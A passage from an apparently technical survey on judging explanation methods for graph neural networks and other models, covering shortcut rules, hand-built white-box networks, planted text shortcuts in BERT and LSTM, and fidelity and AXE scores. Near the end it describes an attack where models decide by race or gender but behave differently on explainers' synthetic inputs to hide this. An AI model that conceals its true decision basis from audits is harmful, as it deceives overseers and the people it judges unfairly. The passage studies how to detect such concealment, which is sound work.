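High test accuracy can't replace these checks. The test graphs come from the same generator as the training graphs, so a rule that separates one set by accident will separate the other too. Adding more test graphs doesn't help, because every BA-2Motifs graph with a house has one more edge than every graph with a cycle, so counting edges would still separate them. Low accuracy shows that the network hasn't learned the intended rule properly, but perfect accuracy is consistent with any rule that works on this data.

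The problem extends to graph neural networks that produce their own explanations. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* shows that many such networks can reach the lowest possible error over the whole distribution of graphs while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect these explanations.

The cheapest check is to look for simple rules before training anything. One can compute the number of nodes, the number of edges and the average degree for each graph, and see whether a threshold on any of them separates the classes. Fontanesi and colleagues did this for four datasets, and average degree alone was enough for three of them. In the fourth, HouseColors, the classes differ in whether the attached houses are green or blue, and average degrees run from 2.03 to 2.35 in both. On that dataset CAM and Integrated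 Gradients scored at least 0.947 against the motif labels for all three kinds of network. (If only houses contain green and blue nodes, a network could still ignore the shape and look for the colour. Labels on the nodes would then be right, and labels on the edges would be wrong.)

Another check is to train a limited network, such as one with a single round or one that receives only the node features. If this network succeeds, the task doesn't require the motif. For PROTEINS, a real dataset in which the network has to recognise enzymes, Müller and colleagues' network only counted how many nodes represented certain chemical structures and did not use the connections between them.

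Training several architectures several times each can reveal a rival rule that nobody thought of. If the networks are equally accurate but an explainer's score varies a lot between them, they may have learned different rules, or the explainer may work better on some architectures. Similar scores are only weak evidence that the networks use the labelled parts, since they could all have learned the same shortcut.

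Changing the graph and watching the prediction is more direct, but it requires some care. Suppose one deletes the extra edge from a house in BA-2Motifs and the prediction changes to "cycle". This looks like evidence that the network recognises houses. But the deletion also lowers the number of edges from 26 to 25, so a network that counts edges would change its answer too. A useful test graph has to make the rival rules disagree:

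| Test graph with 25 nodes | Edges | Network that recognises both motifs | Network that looks only for houses | Network that counts edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 26 | House | House | House |
| Cycle | 25 | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle |
| Cycle, with an extra link in the base | 26 | Cycle | Cycle | House |
| House, with a link missing from the base | 25 | House | House | Cycle |
| No motif | 24 | No right answer | Cycle | Cycle |

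The third and fourth rows distinguish edge counting from the other two rules. The last row can expose a default answer, because a network that confidently outputs "cycle" when there is no cycle can't have needed one. None of these altered graphs occurs in the training data (the fourth is split into two pieces), so one strange prediction is weak evidence, but consistent answers across hundreds of such graphs would be strong evidence.

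Changing the unlabelled parts is also worthwhile. Proszewska and colleagues showed that replacing the labelled atoms with carbon ruined their network's predictions on several tasks. The network therefore needed those atoms, but it may also have used other parts. For MixMotif, one could test this by moving a motif to the other type of base graph. If the prediction changes to match the new base, the motif labels are wrong for that network.

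### When a reference explanation is still useful

If a network passes these tests, the labels are a reasonable standard for explanations of that network. Some evidence suggests that this is often the case. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan and colleagues scored explainers both against labels and by removing or keeping parts of the graph, using BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and their filtered mutagenicity data. The two kinds of score were highly correlated across explainers, which would be hard to account for if the networks had ignored the labelled parts altogether. But the correlation is only about which explainers do better overall, and it could still occur if the labels covered too much of a motif.

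Labels are also useful for checking the network instead of the explainer. CAM's explanations of a one-round network matched the degree labels, which was consistent with what the network must have been doing. An engineer who has tested an explainer this way can apply it to a deeper network and check whether its explanations match the motif. A low score is then a reason to investigate the network.

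When a trained network passes the tests, the result applies only to that network. Another network trained on the same dataset may use a different rule. Benchmark builders could avoid this problem by distributing the tested networks with the graphs, or by constructing a network to follow a known rule.

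## Building models whose important inputs are known in advance

Tests on a trained network can show that it probably uses the labelled parts, but they can't exclude every rival rule. Some researchers avoid this problem by deciding what the model uses before testing any explainer. They set the model's weights by hand, or train it on data designed to teach it a known rule, and then check whether explainers find the inputs the rule depends on. Models whose internal logic people can read are called white-box models. DFKI's reference page lists linear regressions, decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights among the white-box models researchers have used this way.

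Knowing the rule completely still leaves one decision open, which is what "important" means.

### One rule, several correct explanations

Suppose a model outputs 1 if input A or input B is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Here are three common ways to decide which of them mattered.

If inputs are scored by removing one at a time, A and B both score 0. Removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still present.

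If the explanation is the **smallest sufficient set** of inputs, it is either A or B, because each alone produces a 1, and nothing favours one over the other.

Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie SHAP, divide credit among the inputs by averaging how much each one raises the output over every order in which they can be added. If either A or B alone raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding the other has no further effect, whichever comes first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half the orders, so each scores ½.

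Now suppose that the model also receives several inputs that it ignores, and that a benchmark labels A and B important:

| Definition | Score of A | Score of B | Important set | AUC against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change when removed alone | 0 | 0 | Empty | 0.5 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 1 | 0 (or the reverse) | Either one | 0.75 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | Both | 1 |

An explainer that computes any of these correctly has made no mistake about the model, yet the AUCs run from chance to perfect.

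The definitions disagree because the inputs are redundant. If the model required both A and B, removing either would change the output, only the pair would be sufficient, and each would have a Shapley value of ½. All three definitions would then mark both inputs as important. A benchmark builder can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing rules without redundant inputs.

The formula used to write the rule can also affect the importance scores. When the inputs are 0 or 1, max(A, B) and A + B − AB give the same output. But a gradient explainer measures how the output responds to a slight change in each input. At A = B = 1, the slopes of A + B − AB with respect to A and B are 1 − B and 1 − A, which are both 0, so neither input gets any importance. With max(A, B), the software may assign the whole gradient to one of the tied inputs. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight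 line from an all-zero input to the real one, and for A + B − AB it gives each input ½.

### Graph networks with hand-set weights

Monti et al. (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, apply the white-box approach to graphs. They built three types of white-box node classifier to test whether an explainer is true to the model, objecting that benchmarks with a planted rule test whether it is true to the data. Their principle is that an explainer should detect whether a model relies on a particular feature to classify a node.

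Monti et al. then proved that, for these classifiers, the features able to change a classification correspond to a set of important features defined in advance. This proof replaces the weakest step in a planted-motif benchmark, the assumption that the network uses the motif. It also settles the definition of an important feature, which is one that can change the class if altered. In tests on synthetic and real data, easily overlooked technical details often affected the explainers' results in counter-intuitive ways.

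Two of the same researchers extended the approach from features to edges. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, set a network's weights to imitate label propagation, in which nodes of unknown class adopt the majority class of their neighbours. A node known to be in class 0 starts with the numbers (1, 0), a node in class 1 with (0, 1), and an unlabelled node with (0, 0). In each round, a node adds up its neighbours' numbers, multiplies the total by

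$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and replaces negative results with zero. A node with five neighbours in class 0 and three in class 1 gets a total of (5, 3). The multiplication turns this into (2, −2), and the last step leaves (2, 0), so the node joins class 0 with a lead of two.

Nerini and colleagues look for minimal sets of edges whose removal brings the probability of the predicted class down to 0.5 or lower. They label an edge important if it belongs to at least one such set. In the example, removing one class-0 edge leaves a majority of four to three, so the prediction stands. Removing any two produces a tie. Each of the five class-0 edges belongs to some pair of this kind, so all five are important. The three class-1 edges are not, because removing them only increases the lead. (In the A-or-B model, this definition would mark both inputs.)

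For a network with two rounds, they prove that the important edges include every path to the target from a node that started in the predicted class, if the neighbour in between also has that class after one round. They tested five explainers on random graphs and on three real citation networks. SubgraphX was much slower than the rest and gave worse explanations, and the published scores cover only the other four. Of those four, LRP passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, and Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient method. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for 100 nodes in each citation network.

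| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv | OGBN-ArXiv, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.969 |
| Deconvolution | 0.913 | 0.953 | 0.657 | 0.962 |
| LRP | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.992 |

The explainers repeatedly marked edges leading into a neighbour of the target as important, even when they had scored that neighbour's own link to the target as unimportant. In a two-round network, a message sent along those edges can reach the target only through that link, so Nerini and colleagues corrected the error by lowering the edges' scores.

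They traced another error to rounding. In dense graphs, LRP and Deconvolution gave many edges scores very close to zero. Multiplying the network's weights by a constant below 1 leaves every classification unchanged, yet it made Deconvolution perform about as well as Integrated Gradients on the densest random graph. Two networks that classify every node identically can therefore get explanations of very different quality.

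This benchmark formally requires every important edge to outscore every other edge in absolute value. The requirement is flawed because, taken literally, it penalises an explainer for giving class-1 edges large negative scores, even though those edges do count against the prediction. The correction treats negative scores as unimportant, so the experiments probably ranked the signed scores instead.

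### Hand-built detectors for real molecules

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set by hand the weights of 14 graph networks that each detect one chemical pattern. An atom's message gets through only if the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond between them all fit the pattern. The network puts the pattern together piece by piece over several rounds, with the largest pattern taking seven. The researchers tested each network on molecules with its pattern and on more than five million real molecules without it, including near misses, and found no errors.

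None of the patterns contains a ring, because ordinary message passing can't reliably detect rings. This excludes benzene, which many of the older benchmarks use.

The labels cover every atom in every copy of the pattern, so a molecule with two copies is a real A-or-B case. Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two alternative final steps. One takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other uses a longer version of A + B − AB. Both versions classify molecules perfectly, but the choice made a large difference to the explainers:

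- Integrated Gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns with the product formula, but for only one with the maximum.
- Plain gradients did well with the maximum, except that they marked only one copy when a molecule had several. With the product formula they failed, because the output is flat once the network has found the pattern.
- GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were mostly no better than random with either.

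Since the weights are readable, the researchers could often find out why an explainer failed. For example, PGExplainer scores an edge using the numbers computed for the edge's two atoms in the last round. In these networks, those numbers are all zeros for many atoms, including atoms in the pattern, so PGExplainer can't tell their edges apart.

Integrated Gradients made a subtler mistake on two molecules, where it ranked a carbon outside the pattern above some of the atoms inside it. Adding or removing this carbon doesn't change the output. But Integrated Gradients increases all the atoms together from zero to full strength, which creates intermediate inputs that match no real molecule. At some of these, near the network's threshold, slightly increasing the carbon did raise the output. For another pattern, Matuszek and colleagues then built a second network that makes the same predictions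 as the original on real molecules but also passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Integrated Gradients had been perfect on the original network, but on the second it assigned importance to atoms outside the pattern.

They "strongly caution" against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard, and recommend it for diagnosing individual failures.

### Measuring what a trained model uses

Hand-set weights aren't the only option. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, train their models in the ordinary way and get the labels by experiment. They build on FunnyBirds, whose artificial birds have a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. The importance of a part is the change in the model's output when they remove it:

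$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input without part $j$. In the FunnyBirds design, the training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the model. The labels also describe the model even when its predictions are wrong, which was useful here because one of the three models had an F1 of only 0.63.

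The framework extends FunnyBirds to three kinds of data. The first is black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, in 47 classes. The second is time series, which record the distance from the bird's centre to its outline at each point around the edge. The third is a table in which each row has three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and a yes-or-no label that depends on whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6.

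None of the explainers closely matched the labels on the birds. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the best result was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs, had the lowest similarity on silhouettes (0.29) but the highest AUC (0.93). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's segmentation step separated the bird from the background, but LIME then failed to assign importance to the right parts of the bird.

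Their definition is the one in the first row of the A-or-B table, so it gives no credit to redundant evidence. For example, if a bird's wings and beak each identify its class, removing either one may barely change the output. Both parts would then get labels near zero, even if the network uses both.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient method scored 0.98 and the other five scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The labels make the gradient method's lead almost inevitable, because the researchers "remove" a number by lowering it by one step of 0.01. The output then changes by very nearly the slope times 0.01, and the gradient method reports the slope.

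Other explainers answer a different question. The rule behind the labels is

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

For the input (1, 0.2, 0.2), the three terms are 0.5, 0.077 and 0.039, which add up to 0.616, so the answer is yes. Lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat there. Lowering $x_2$ by one step reduces it by 0.0037, about 60 times as much. If the network follows the rule, $x_1$ is almost irrelevant according to the labels. But setting $x_1$ to zero would cut the sum to 0.116. Integrated Gradients compared each input with zero in this experiment, so ranking $x_1$ first would be reasonable for this method but would lower its score.

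### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted to know which explainers would reveal that a text classifier had learned a shortcut. They took three datasets, two of film reviews and one of online comments labelled for toxicity, and added examples in which made-up marker words determined the label. These examples increased each dataset by 20%. The markers followed one of three rules:

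- A single marker determines the label.
- A marker determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- Two markers appear, and their order determines the label.

For the two-word rules, they also inserted single marker words into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one marker word alone did not indicate the label. The model then needs both words to apply the rule, which avoids the A-or-B problem.

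They trained two kinds of language network on the data, an LSTM, which reads text in sequence, and BERT, a transformer. They then tested whether the networks had learned the shortcut, a step that planted-motif benchmarks usually lack. On new texts where only the markers predicted the label, the networks were at least 99.7% accurate, so they had learned it. Networks trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing they could have learned from that data would have helped. The explainers performed about the same when the markers contradicted the text's original label.

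The table gives the share of marker words that the explainer ranked at the top in the shorter film reviews. "The top" means the top word for the single-marker rule and the top two words for the other rules.

| Explainer | LSTM: single | LSTM: with second word | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: with second word | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
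| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The two gradient rows use the same gradients but condense them differently. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word has a list of gradients that must be reduced to one score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length works almost perfectly for BERT, but taking the mean works badly, probably because positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another team found only 12% to 13% of single-word shortcuts.

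These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences may not mean much. The large differences are hard to dismiss, and some of the best methods for one network are among the worst for the other.

A known rule is much weaker evidence of what a trained network uses if nobody has checked that the network follows it. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 features, labelled them using a rule that depended on only five or six, and computed the reference explanations from that rule. Katakam left out misclassified examples because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer, but it may have used them for right answers too. The networks fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, so they had learned something beyond the rule. On one task, SHAP gave 41% of the importance to irrelevant features, compared with 24%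 for Katakam's own method, which filters out gradient directions that are weak across the training data. The lower figure counts as better on this benchmark, even though the network may have used those features.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

The main objection to constructed models is that they may not behave like trained ones, and some direct evidence supports this. In WOMBAT's outlier test, Integrated Gradients never singled out an atom in a molecule without the pattern. When B-XAIC applied the same test to trained networks, Integrated Gradients singled out atoms in 61% of such molecules. The likely reason is that WOMBAT's networks output exactly zero when the pattern is absent, so there is nothing to explain. A trained network usually still responds somewhat to the atoms that are present.

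The same explanation method can also score very differently on different constructed models. GNNExplainer was nearly perfect on Nerini and colleagues' label-propagation network and close to random on most of WOMBAT's networks. The tests differed in other ways, including the settings (10,000 optimisation steps for the label-propagation network, the software's defaults for WOMBAT), so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the models.

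Defenders of white-box tests can reply that we have no reason to trust an explainer on a model we don't understand if it fails on one we do. This correctly answers anyone who says the explainer works for every network, since one clear failure disproves that claim. But whether it also fails on ordinary networks depends on whether they share the cause of the failure.

Plain gradients fail in WOMBAT because the output is flat. This failure probably carries over to trained networks, since a very confident one can also have a nearly flat output. PGExplainer fails because many atoms end with identical numbers. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen in trained networks when many rounds of message passing make the nodes too alike, but they haven't shown that it does. They leave open how common these failures are in trained networks. The same question arises for small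 language models that researchers build around a known internal circuit.

Success on a known model carries over to other models even less reliably. The LSTM and BERT networks learned the same shortcuts almost perfectly, but an explainer's score on one poorly predicted its score on the other. With the planted-shortcut method, an engineer can retrain a copy of the model that needs explaining, using the same data plus a few markers. The copy will be much closer to the original than any hand-set network. But a marker that appears nowhere else in the data and always determines the label is probably easier to find than a real shortcut, such as a director's name that only makes a good review more likely.

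## Scoring without labels by removing or keeping parts of the input

Most trained networks have no labels for the true explanation, because nobody planted the evidence or set the weights by hand. But anyone with access to the network can delete the input elements that an explainer marked and check whether the prediction changes, or delete everything else and check whether it stays the same. Researchers call the resulting scores fidelity.

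### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a network gives its predicted class $c$ a probability of $f_c(G)$ for a graph $G$, and an explainer marks a part $S$ of the graph. The two standard scores are

$$\text{Fid}^+ = f_c(G) - f_c(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = f_c(G) - f_c(S)$$

where $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the marked part. $\text{Fid}^+$ measures necessity. A large drop means that the prediction needed the marked part, so higher is better. $\text{Fid}^-$ measures sufficiency. A small drop means that the marked part produces the prediction by itself, so lower is better.

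The class $c$ is always the one the network originally predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing explanations of node classifiers, also defines a version that checks against the true label, for people who want to understand the data rather than the network. Either score can be negative. For example, if the marked elements were evidence against the class, removing them raises its probability.

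A coarser version of each score measures only whether the predicted class changes. Averaging over many graphs then gives a percentage, which is easy to read but ignores how much the probability changes. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change, but a fall from 0.97 to 0.51 does not.

The names of these scores can be confusing. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) uses plus for keeping the marked part and minus for removing it, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) appears to do the same, judging by its formulas. *BAGEL* uses "sufficiency" for a drop in probability, so lower is better, while other papers use it for a success rate, for which higher is better.

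### Bigger explanations score better

Suppose a network classifies a graph of 18 edges as toxic or harmless using only six of the edges. The network counts how many of the six are present, subtracts 2.5 and passes the result through a sigmoid to get the probability of "toxic". With all six present, the probability is 0.97. An explainer correctly ranks those six edges at the top.

| Edges marked | Probability without them | Probability with only them | $\text{Fid}^+$ | $\text{Fid}^-$ | Removal changes the class | Keeping preserves the class |
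|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.59 | No | No |
| Top 4 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Top 6 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| All 18 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |

The ranking is the same in every row, but going from two edges to four turns a poor result into a good one. The changed-class versions go from complete failure at two edges to complete success at four. They stay the same at six, although the top four edges leave out a third of what the network uses.

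Marking the whole graph as important gets the best possible scores but explains nothing. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* warns of a bias toward redundant explanations and recommends labels where they are reliable. A large explanation can also hide a bad explainer. Twelve random edges include four of the six important ones on average, and when they do, they get exactly the same scores as the perfect explainer's top four. The difference is obvious at equal sizes, where removing four random edges lowers the probability by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.59 for the top four.

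Comparisons therefore need explanations of equal size. Amara and colleagues argue that no size is right in general, and keep the top ten edges in every graph. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares methods at matched levels of sparsity, and *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) reports explanation size as a separate result. But any single size is arbitrary, and one explainer may score higher than another at five edges and lower at 20. Plotting the scores against size shows where the ranking changes. *BAGEL* averages its scores over several sizes, while Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, compute the area under the removal curve from zero to half of the edges. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes papers for not specifying the threshold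 behind such scores.

On ten real datasets, Amara and colleagues found that most of their 12 explainers gave sufficient explanations but few gave necessary ones. Only three explainers exceeded 0.6 on $\text{Fid}^+$ in any setting. Redundant evidence is probably part of the reason, as in the A-or-B model. A paper in a citation network may have dozens of links to papers in its own field, so removing ten of them leaves plenty of evidence.

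One of those three is the trivial distance baseline, which doesn't use the network at all. It probably does well because cutting the nearest links isolates the node, which would disrupt almost any graph network's predictions.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Removing an edge can mean deleting it from the graph, or leaving it in place and silencing the messages that pass along it. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so each has a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, while silencing them leaves it at 1/3.

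Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two types of removal are equivalent for networks that simply add up messages, such as GIN. They can differ in graph convolutional networks, which adjust the weights for the number of links, and in networks with attention. The researchers scored GNNExplainer's rankings under both types of removal on 11 combinations of dataset and network of these kinds, and the scores clearly differed in seven.

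The score also depends on which output is measured. In the 18-edge example, each important edge adds exactly 1 to the logit, the number that enters the sigmoid, but removing the first one lowers the probability by 0.05 and removing the fourth lowers it by 0.24. For a graph convolutional network on BA-2Motifs, Di Mauro and colleagues found that silencing had the larger effect on the logit and deletion had the larger effect on the probability. A fidelity score should therefore be reported with the type of removal and the quantity measured. With either type of removal, the network may be computing something unlike anything it computed in training.

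### Comparing the whole output

$\text{Fid}^-$ follows only the predicted class. The unfaithfulness score in GraphXAI compares the probabilities of all classes before and after keeping only the marked part:

$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}, \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the original probability distribution and $q$ is the distribution from the marked part alone. The KL divergence is 0 when the two are identical and has no upper limit, so the exponential keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. In the 18-edge example, the top two edges score 0.56 and the top four score 0.11.

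With three classes, unfaithfulness can detect changes that $\text{Fid}^-$ misses. If the probabilities go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), $\text{Fid}^-$ is 0 but unfaithfulness is 0.20. Unfaithfulness also penalises added confidence. If the marked part alone raises the predicted class from 0.70 to 0.99 in a two-class problem, $\text{Fid}^-$ is −0.29, which looks excellent, while unfaithfulness is 0.54. That penalty is useful for testing whether the marked part reproduces the network's output, but not for testing only whether it supports the prediction.

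Unfaithfulness, like the accuracy score of Agarwal and colleagues, depends on their 25% cut-off, and it needs to be compared with a random baseline. For node features on their main artificial dataset, the best explainer's unfaithfulness was only 0.001 lower than that of random masks.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency against labels

In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan and colleagues use the changed-class versions under the names probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS). For $n$ graphs $G_k$ with explanations $S_k$, and with $\hat{y}$ as the predicted class,

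$$\text{PN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(G_k \setminus S_k) \neq \hat{y}(G_k)], \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(S_k) = \hat{y}(G_k)]$$

Higher values are better for both quantities. Their names come from causal inference, but they are percentages of explanations that pass a test. *RACE* (2026) reports the same two quantities "without claiming causal probabilities", which seems the safer description.

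To check whether these scores could replace labels, Tan and colleagues used three labeled datasets: BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and their filtered mutagenicity data. They ranked four explainers by a combination of PN and PS, ranked them again by F1 against the labels, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 1.00 on all three datasets. When they used accuracy instead of F1, Kendall's correlation fell to 0.66 on two of them, which corresponds to one pair of explainers in the opposite order.

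This is encouraging, but four explainers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match on one dataset would happen by luck one time in 24. The three datasets are not independent tests, since the same method came first on all of them. Some gaps were also tiny, such as the one on BA-Shapes between second and third place, which had combined scores of 56.5% and 55.9%. The result supports using PN and PS to separate clearly better explainers from clearly worse ones, on networks that probably use the labelled parts.

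### When explainers optimise their own grade

GNNExplainer adjusts its mask to maximise the probability of the predicted class on the masked graph. Since $f_c(G)$ is fixed, this amounts to minimising $\text{Fid}^-$, apart from the size penalties. Grading GNNExplainer by $\text{Fid}^-$ therefore mostly tests how well its search worked, and gives weak evidence that sufficiency was the right objective.

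Tan and colleagues' results on the filtered mutagenicity data show this pattern. Their own method, CF², searches for a small part of the graph that passes both tests. Its training loss penalises the mask unless the predicted class leads the runner-up by a margin when only the marked part is kept, and trails it by the same margin when that part is removed.

| Explainer | What it searches for | PN | PS | Edges marked |
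|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | A part that preserves the prediction | 72% | 97% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Removals that change the prediction | 96% | 7% | 7.7 |
| CF² | Both | 97% | 100% | 15.0 |

Each method scores well on the property it searches for. Explanation size accounts for some of the contrast, because CF-GNNExplainer marks half as many edges as the others. On BA-Shapes, where all three mark about six edges, GNNExplainer beats CF-GNNExplainer on PS by only 46% to 41%. GNNExplainer's 46% also shows that optimising a score doesn't guarantee a high one. It optimises a mask of fractional weights, but the test keeps some edges whole and drops the rest.

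CF² also had the highest F1 against the labels on all three labelled datasets, so its lead there is more than an artefact of the scoring. On the datasets without labels, its lead on PN and PS could come entirely from having trained on those two scores.

People often overlook the circularity. *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains intrusion alerts to security analysts, reports that removing GNNExplainer's edges lowers the probability by 0.82 and keeping only those edges lowers it by 0.15, and concludes that these edges are "the primary drivers" of the detection. But a small drop when only the chosen edges are kept is close to what GNNExplainer optimizes for. The 0.82 is better evidence, because GNNExplainer's standard objective doesn't include the effect of removing edges, but it means little without the number of edges removed. In the 18-edge example, marking every edge as important would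 beat both figures.

An explainer can have this advantage without any training. Integrated Gradients gradually scales the edges up from zero, either in the graph's structure or in the messages. Di Mauro and colleagues built rankings both ways and scored each under both types of removal. In nine of 11 combinations, each ranking scored higher than the other under the type of removal used to build it. For GNNExplainer this happened in only four, but that figure is hard to interpret because the rankings often changed between runs.

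### The case against both labels and removal

Rawal and colleagues go further and argue that both families of scores are flawed. They work with tables, such as medical or credit records, where an explanation gives each column a signed importance. They propose three principles for a score:

- **Local contextualisation:** it should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always prefer the same explanation for different models.
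- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

Label comparison fails the model test when the labels come with the data. It fails the input test in benchmarks of linear models, which commonly use the model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal and colleagues note that many of these scores compare only how features are ranked. Such a score rates an explanation the same for a model with feature weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature barely matters in the first model and matters almost as much as the other feature in the second.

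These objections apply more to common practice than to labels themselves. Nerini and colleagues compute labels for each prediction from the network's behaviour, so the labels change with the input and the model.

Rawal and colleagues extend the circularity argument to removal and similar tests. Many such tests make random changes to an input and check how well the importance scores predict the model's response. The scores that predict it best are, by definition, the best explanation. If the changes are Gaussian noise and the test uses squared error, LIME finds those scores. As the noise shrinks, the best scores approach the gradient, and another choice of sampling gives SHAP. The choice of test therefore determines which method wins. The argument is looser for PGI, one of the two measures they test, because PGI only records how far the output moves when noise is added to the top-ranked features.

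Their example has two features and data in four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. For an input at (2, 2), a small amount of noise never moves the first feature below zero, so PGI gives both features a score of 0. Noise large enough to do so also produces points in the empty space between clusters. Choosing a suitable amount of noise requires some idea of the correct explanation.

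### How AXE computes its score

Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, never alters an input. It asks whether the features that an explanation marks are enough to guess the model's output from other, real inputs. For each input, it:

1. takes the $n$ features with the largest importance, ignoring sign
2. finds the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone
3. predicts the model's output from its outputs on those neighbours
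4. checks whether the guess matches the model's actual output.

The score is the share of inputs for which it matches. The published algorithm doesn't exclude an input from its own neighbours. An implementation should, because with $k = 1$ an input would otherwise match itself. To avoid choosing $n$, one can compute the score for every $n$ and take the area under the curve.

In the four-cluster example, if an explanation marks the first feature, the neighbours come from the two right-hand clusters. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the score is close to 1. If the explanation marks the second feature, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the outputs are split evenly, so the score is about 0.5.

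For the diabetes prediction on which four explainers disagreed, AXE with four features and five neighbours scored SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients is one neighbour out of five. The scores also don't show whether body mass index counted for or against diabetes in this case, because AXE ignores the signs of attributions.

### Catching a model that hides its use of race

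The main experiment uses an attack on explainers that other researchers published in 2019. In this attack, a model decides by a protected feature, race or gender, on real records. On the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generate, it behaves as if a harmless "foil" feature mattered, so the explainer reports the foil instead. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. For each model, they compared an explanation that names the protected feature with explanations that name a foil, and counted a success if the first scored higher.

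AXE succeeded on all ten models. PGI succeeded on seven, and PGU, which perturbs the least important features, succeeded on three. The count of seven overstates PGI's success, because the test ignores features that are neither protected nor foils. On two of the COMPAS models, which predict reoffending, PGI scored those features more than ten times as high as race. If the protected feature also had to score higher than those features, PGI would clearly succeed on only four models, while AXE would still succeed on all ten.

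The test suits AXE very well, though, because the models' outputs depend almost entirely on one feature, so people who share its value nearly always get the same output. AXE gave the protected feature at least 0.955 every time and the foils at most 0.765. The results show that the attack fools PGI and PGU but not AXE, though models that combine many features would be a harder test.

Rawal and colleagues also compared AXE with eight older measures on four datasets. PGI and PGU gave random explanations particularly high rankings, which is a serious failing. AXE's results were broadly similar whether it used one, three, five or nine neighbours.

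### What AXE assumes

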